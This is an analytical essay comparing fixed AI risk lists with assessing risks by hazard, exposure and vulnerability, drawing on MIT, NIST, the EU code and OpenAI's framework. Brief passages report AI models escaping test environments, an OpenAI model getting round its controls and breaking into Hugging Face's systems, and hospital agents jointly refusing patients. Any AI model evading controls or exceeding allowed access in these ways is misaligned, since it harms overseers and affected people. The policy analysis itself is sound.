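Chin then traces a pathway for each risk. In the sudden case, a developer creates a superintelligent AI system (the hazard), the system makes biological weapons and builds drones (the event), and humanity dies out (the consequence). Chin takes this scenario from a work of fiction and accepts that some readers will find it unrealistic. Most of the remedies, such as halting development when models approach a dangerous ability to automate AI research, come early in the pathway, and there may be little anyone can do once the system exists.

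In the gradual case, companies adopt AI systems that are good at many kinds of work. The systems displace workers, who can no longer pay for basic needs, and people lose their autonomy. The hazard is a useful product that most people want, so Chin places the remedies later in the chain of events, in how society adopts AI and supports people who lose their jobs. A ban on dangerous models would do little, because this harm can happen without any single model being dangerous.

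Chin compares the sudden case to the 1973 military coup in Chile, which removed an elected government six months after its coalition had increased its share of the vote to 44 per cent, and the gradual case to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped to wipe almost $1 trillion off US share prices. Traders had taken years to adopt the algorithms, but prices collapsed within minutes. The crash shows how a slow build-up can end in sudden failure, but prices rebounded in less than half an hour, so it does not show how people could lose control permanently.

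Some of the ratings are doubtful. Chin defines an internalised harm as one that falls mainly on those directly involved in the activity, yet gives that rating to sudden loss of control, even though everyone dies in the example and most of the victims would have had no part in building the system. Chin also rates gradual loss of control as "variable" for competency and order in one place, but as "competent" and "first-order" in the paper's summary. The difference matters because Chin attaches remedies to the ratings, with tests of dangerous capabilities for "competent" risks and work on making systems more trustworthy for "incompetent" ones.

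The dimensions are also too coarse to replace categories. Chin rates weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks identically on every dimension except entity, allowing that AI systems might carry out a cyberattack without human involvement. An assessor could not learn from these ratings that the first danger calls for screening DNA orders and the second for repairing software. That information comes from the pathways, but Chin traces only one scenario for each risk and does not estimate its probability or severity.

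### Risks that nobody listed

The main reason to use a list is that people forget things. If an assessor working from memory has a 95 per cent chance of thinking of each of 24 categories, independently of the others, the chance of remembering all of them is 0.95²⁴, or about 29 per cent. Gipiškis, San Joaquin, Chin and colleagues (2024) defend checklists on these grounds in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*. They argue that safety engineers assume people make mistakes, and that going through a list makes people less likely to overlook a source of risk. They compiled their own catalogue for this purpose, but warn that it is not exhaustive and should serve as a starting point.

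A fixed list contains only the risks its authors knew about and chose to include. In the documents that Slattery and colleagues reviewed, the average framework covered eight of the 24 subdomains, and none covered more than 20. Only 7 per cent mentioned risks from several AI systems interacting. NIST deliberately left out speculative risks from more advanced systems, so its 12 risks do not include loss of control. The World Internet Conference notes that by 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had crossed the boundaries of test environments and affected real systems. The Anthropic cases involved badly configured tests, but the OpenAI model had got round its controls. A developer that checked only NIST's list would have had no prompt to look for such behaviour.

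Assessing a risk by parts can sometimes reveal a danger that has no category yet. For example, every hospital in a region might use an AI agent to decide whether to accept patients from other hospitals. If each agent learns to refuse patients when it predicts that the others will refuse them, ambulances could have nowhere to go on a busy night, even though no agent has malfunctioned and nobody has misused one. An assessor with NIST's list might test each agent for invented facts and bias and find nothing. An assessor who asked which patients depend on the agents, and what would happen if several refused at once, would have a better chance of noticing the problem. But breaking a risk into parts does not ensure that an assessor will think to consider the agents at all.

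### The same harm under several headings

The invented drug dose fits at least three of MIT's subdomains: lack of robustness, false information and overreliance. If assessors expect such errors to kill 100 patients a year and record all 100 deaths under each of these, the total comes to 300. They could record each death under only one subdomain, but then the other two would look less important than they are. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their domains overlap.

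In an assessment by parts, the three headings become steps in one account. The system's tendency to invent doses is the hazard, the patients whose doses it sets are exposed, and the nurses' trust makes those patients more vulnerable. The assessor counts the 100 deaths once. Parts can also overlap, and an assessor might count a computer worm's spread twice, but that mistake is easier to find because both figures appear in the same calculation.

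### Audits and comparisons

A fixed list is much easier to audit than an assessment by parts. For each category, an auditor can ask whether the developer ran a test and where the results are. Slattery and colleagues suggest that organisations document how they deal with each relevant subdomain. To audit an assessment by parts, the auditor would also have to check claims about attackers, hospitals and backups, most of which the developer cannot observe.

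A common list also allows large-scale comparisons. For CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), researchers from MIT and CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, sorted more than 1,000 laws, policies and similar documents by the risks, industries and other subjects they cover. This would be impractical if each document used its own risk categories and the researchers had no shared set to apply.

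In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) recorded how OpenAI's April 2025 framework deals with each of the 24 subdomains.

| Treatment in OpenAI's framework | Number of subdomains | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Requests tests for some of the risks | 3 | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; dangerous capabilities; governance failure |
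| Requests some research | 3 | AI pursuing its own goals; lack of capability or robustness; competitive dynamics |
| Allows tests but does not request them | 18 | All the others, including discrimination, fraud, large-scale influence and power centralisation |

The mapping makes omissions easy to see. Large-scale influence is among the 18 because OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025. Coggins and colleagues conclude that the company should prioritize many more risks, and argue that a capability can cause severe harm without being measurable, new or sudden. They also stress that a "request" is weaker than a demand, since OpenAI's chief executive can bypass the framework's tests.

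But the counts are a poor measure of how much testing OpenAI does. The company tracked three capabilities, and its tests fall into three subdomains of the mapping, but the capabilities and subdomains do not correspond one to one. Biological and chemical weapons share a subdomain with cyberattacks, while AI self-improvement falls into two. If OpenAI had stopped testing only for cyberattacks, the count would have stayed at three, whereas stopping only the self-improvement tests would have reduced it to one.

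Some of the classifications are also strained. Coggins and colleagues put self-improvement under "governance failure" because OpenAI fears that new capabilities could appear faster than it can oversee them. The link is reasonable, but a test of how well a model does AI research does not measure the quality of regulation. They counted "competitive dynamics" as a subject of research because OpenAI says it may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model, though they note that this makes the company more tolerant of danger.

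The mapping shows only that the framework does not require tests for 18 subdomains. OpenAI may still run tests that the framework does not require, and Coggins and colleagues report that it checked its o3 and o4-mini models for bias, invented facts and several other problems outside the framework.

Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether independent researchers would sort the same risks into the same subdomains, and they recommend a study to find out. Until someone does this, a small difference between two developers' counts could be due to who sorted the risks.

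### Room for evasion

The first draft of the EU's code of practice, from November 2024, named six systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. In the copy published by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, developers accept that the taxonomy is not exhaustive and will change as science and society do.

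In its response, *EU AI Act* (2024), Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, objected to most of the list. It thought the greatest danger would come from companies deploying immature AI systems too widely, without bad intentions. For example, faulty AI-written code could cause a worldwide outage like CrowdStrike's in 2024. Hugging Face also suspected that the drafters had taken their categories from the largest developers' own safety frameworks because those developers would readily accept them. If so, the companies subject to the rules had largely chosen what the rules would cover.

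Hugging Face proposed categories based on how harm occurs: inappropriate use of AI in critical settings, security problems caused by the scale of data use, and abuse that AI makes possible on a much larger scale. It suggested research for each category, such as mathematical methods of checking AI-written code. This approach is close to assessment by parts because the categories describe routes to harm and help identify remedies.

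The criticism about accidents was sound. The company also argued against including loss of control, which it called "a speculative notion without a clear definition or threat model", but events have weakened that argument. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's own systems. The break-in was far from a catastrophe and does not show that the worst scenarios are likely. But a rule that allowed only risks with a record of harm would have kept loss of control off the list until after the first serious case.

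The final code of July 2025 requires every signatory to assess four of the six risks. Two were dropped from the mandatory list: automated AI research, which Hugging Face considered at most a factor in other risks, and discrimination, which the company had found better grounded in evidence than most of the others. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the code's examples of other possible risks include threats to critical sectors. A worldwide outage could therefore count, but only if the developer decides that it does.

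This leaves room for the kind of evasion that Karathanasis (2025) feared when analysing the draft in *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*. The AI Act defines systemic risk with terms such as "high-impact" and "significant impact", which Karathanasis finds ambiguous and repetitive. It is unclear where the risk has to come from and how far its effects on the EU market must extend. A developer might concede that a risk is significant but deny that it is systemic, or argue that it fits none of the listed categories.

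The final code did little to resolve the ambiguity. Like the draft, it requires developers who are unsure to consider the probability and severity of the harm and return to the Act's definition, and it adds that they must do so in good faith. Developers must still judge any risk outside the four by the wording that Karathanasis criticised.

Assessment by parts has a different weakness, because a developer that wants a low result can understate several probabilities slightly. If a route to harm has four steps and the developer halves the probability of each, the overall probability falls to a sixteenth, even though each estimate may still look reasonable. With a fixed list, the developer can instead run an easy test under each heading. One of MIT's subdomains covers everything from malware to autonomous weapons, so a single hacking exercise could be counted as testing all of it. An outsider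 can catch a weak test by reading it, but needs independent knowledge of attackers and defences to catch understated probabilities. A fixed list therefore protects better against evasion for the dangers it names, but offers no protection for those it leaves out.

### Cost and the choice of remedy

Compiling a good list takes a lot of work, but one team can do it for everyone. A small company can use MIT's 24 subdomains without reading any of the 74 documents they are based on. Assessors have to repeat an assessment by parts for each model and setting, and much of the information about exposure goes out of date.

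Testing for the listed risks can still be expensive. Hugging Face argued that remote and poorly defined risks burden small developers most, because little shared evidence or free software is available, while large companies can assign their own staff. It suggested that independent researchers study the risks and that developers mainly supply information and apply the findings. This would lower the cost for small companies, but someone would have to pay the researchers, and developers would have to reveal more about their models than many do now.

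Knowing the category of a serious risk gives an assessor little help in choosing how to respond. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which some authors use for a model leaking personal details from its training data and others use for government surveillance. A developer can reduce leaks by removing personal data before training, but that would not stop a government from using the model to watch its citizens. Preventing such surveillance calls for legal limits or restrictions on sales.

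Even within a clear category, the right remedy depends on the parts. For example, the invented drug dose could harm patients at two hospitals for different reasons. At one, the system rarely makes mistakes but nobody checks its output, so the hospital should restore the pharmacists' checks. At the other, pharmacists check every dose but the system makes so many errors that some get through, so the developer should fix the system or the hospital should stop using it. Both hospitals would report the same category of risk, and possibly the same number of deaths.

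The best argument for fixed lists is that an assessor can use them without estimating probabilities, and a developer cannot argue its way out of a named category. This matters most when the danger is grave and nobody can estimate it well, as with biological weapons. The case for assessment by parts is strongest when someone has to choose between remedies, compare two risks within a category, or notice that a danger has grown because more people depend on a system, which a fixed list would not show.

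### Using criteria to revise a list

Several organisations combine the two methods because each covers some of the other's weaknesses. The World Internet Conference starts with its five areas, then assesses how urgent each situation is and how widespread, lasting and reversible its consequences could be. It judges urgency by the harm already occurring, how fast that harm spreads and the time left to intervene. The two assessments determine the response.

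| Urgency | Potential consequences | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| High | Fairly local | Respond quickly and contain the harm |
| Lower | Widespread, building up gradually | Monitor over the long term and adjust early |
| High | Widespread and hard to reverse | Test before deployment and keep the means to intervene |
| Lower | Local and easy to correct | Manage routinely and review from time to time |

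Situations in the same area can belong in different rows. Voice-cloning fraud and help with a biological weapon are both forms of criminal misuse, but the first calls for fast reporting and the second for testing before release. A situation's row can also change over time. The World Internet Conference recommends reassessing risks under routine management when use of a system expands substantially, when people start to use it in high-impact settings or when similar incidents accumulate. It sets no numerical thresholds for urgency or consequences, so two governments could put the same risk in different rows. Its report also leaves out military uses of AI.

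The EU combines the methods in another way, with four fixed risks and a set of criteria for adding others. The European Commission asks developers to extrapolate from current trends in research and adoption when they apply the criteria, which should help them identify a risk before there is much evidence of harm. The experts who chaired the drafting also proposed updating the code through regular reviews, perhaps every two years, and, in rare cases, through emergency changes that could take effect immediately. Two years is a long time for a list of AI risks to go without review, so emergency changes might be needed more often than the chairs expected.

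A developer can use the same idea to reduce the work of assessment. Suppose a quick check of one category takes a day and a full assessment by parts takes 30. Fully assessing all 24 of MIT's subdomains would take 720 days. Quickly checking all 24 and then fully assessing the six that looked most serious would take 24 + 180 = 204 days. The developer could spend another 60 days fully assessing two subdomains chosen at random from the remaining 18. If either proved serious, the developer would know that its quick checks can miss serious risks.

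Criteria can also remove a category from a list, and the reasons are worth recording. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 report to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered. They did this to concentrate on the most uncertain questions and to complement other work, including that of a UN scientific panel. A developer that copied the shorter list without knowing this could easily conclude, wrongly, that the categories were dropped because their harms had become smaller.

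It makes sense to require less evidence for adding a category than for removing one, because a mistaken addition wastes some testing, while a mistaken removal may mean that nobody looks for the danger again. A regulator could add a category based on one credible pathway to severe harm, and remove it only after assessors had examined the hazard, exposure and vulnerability and found the risk small under each plausible scenario. If categories could never be removed, however, the list would grow until developers checked each one only superficially.
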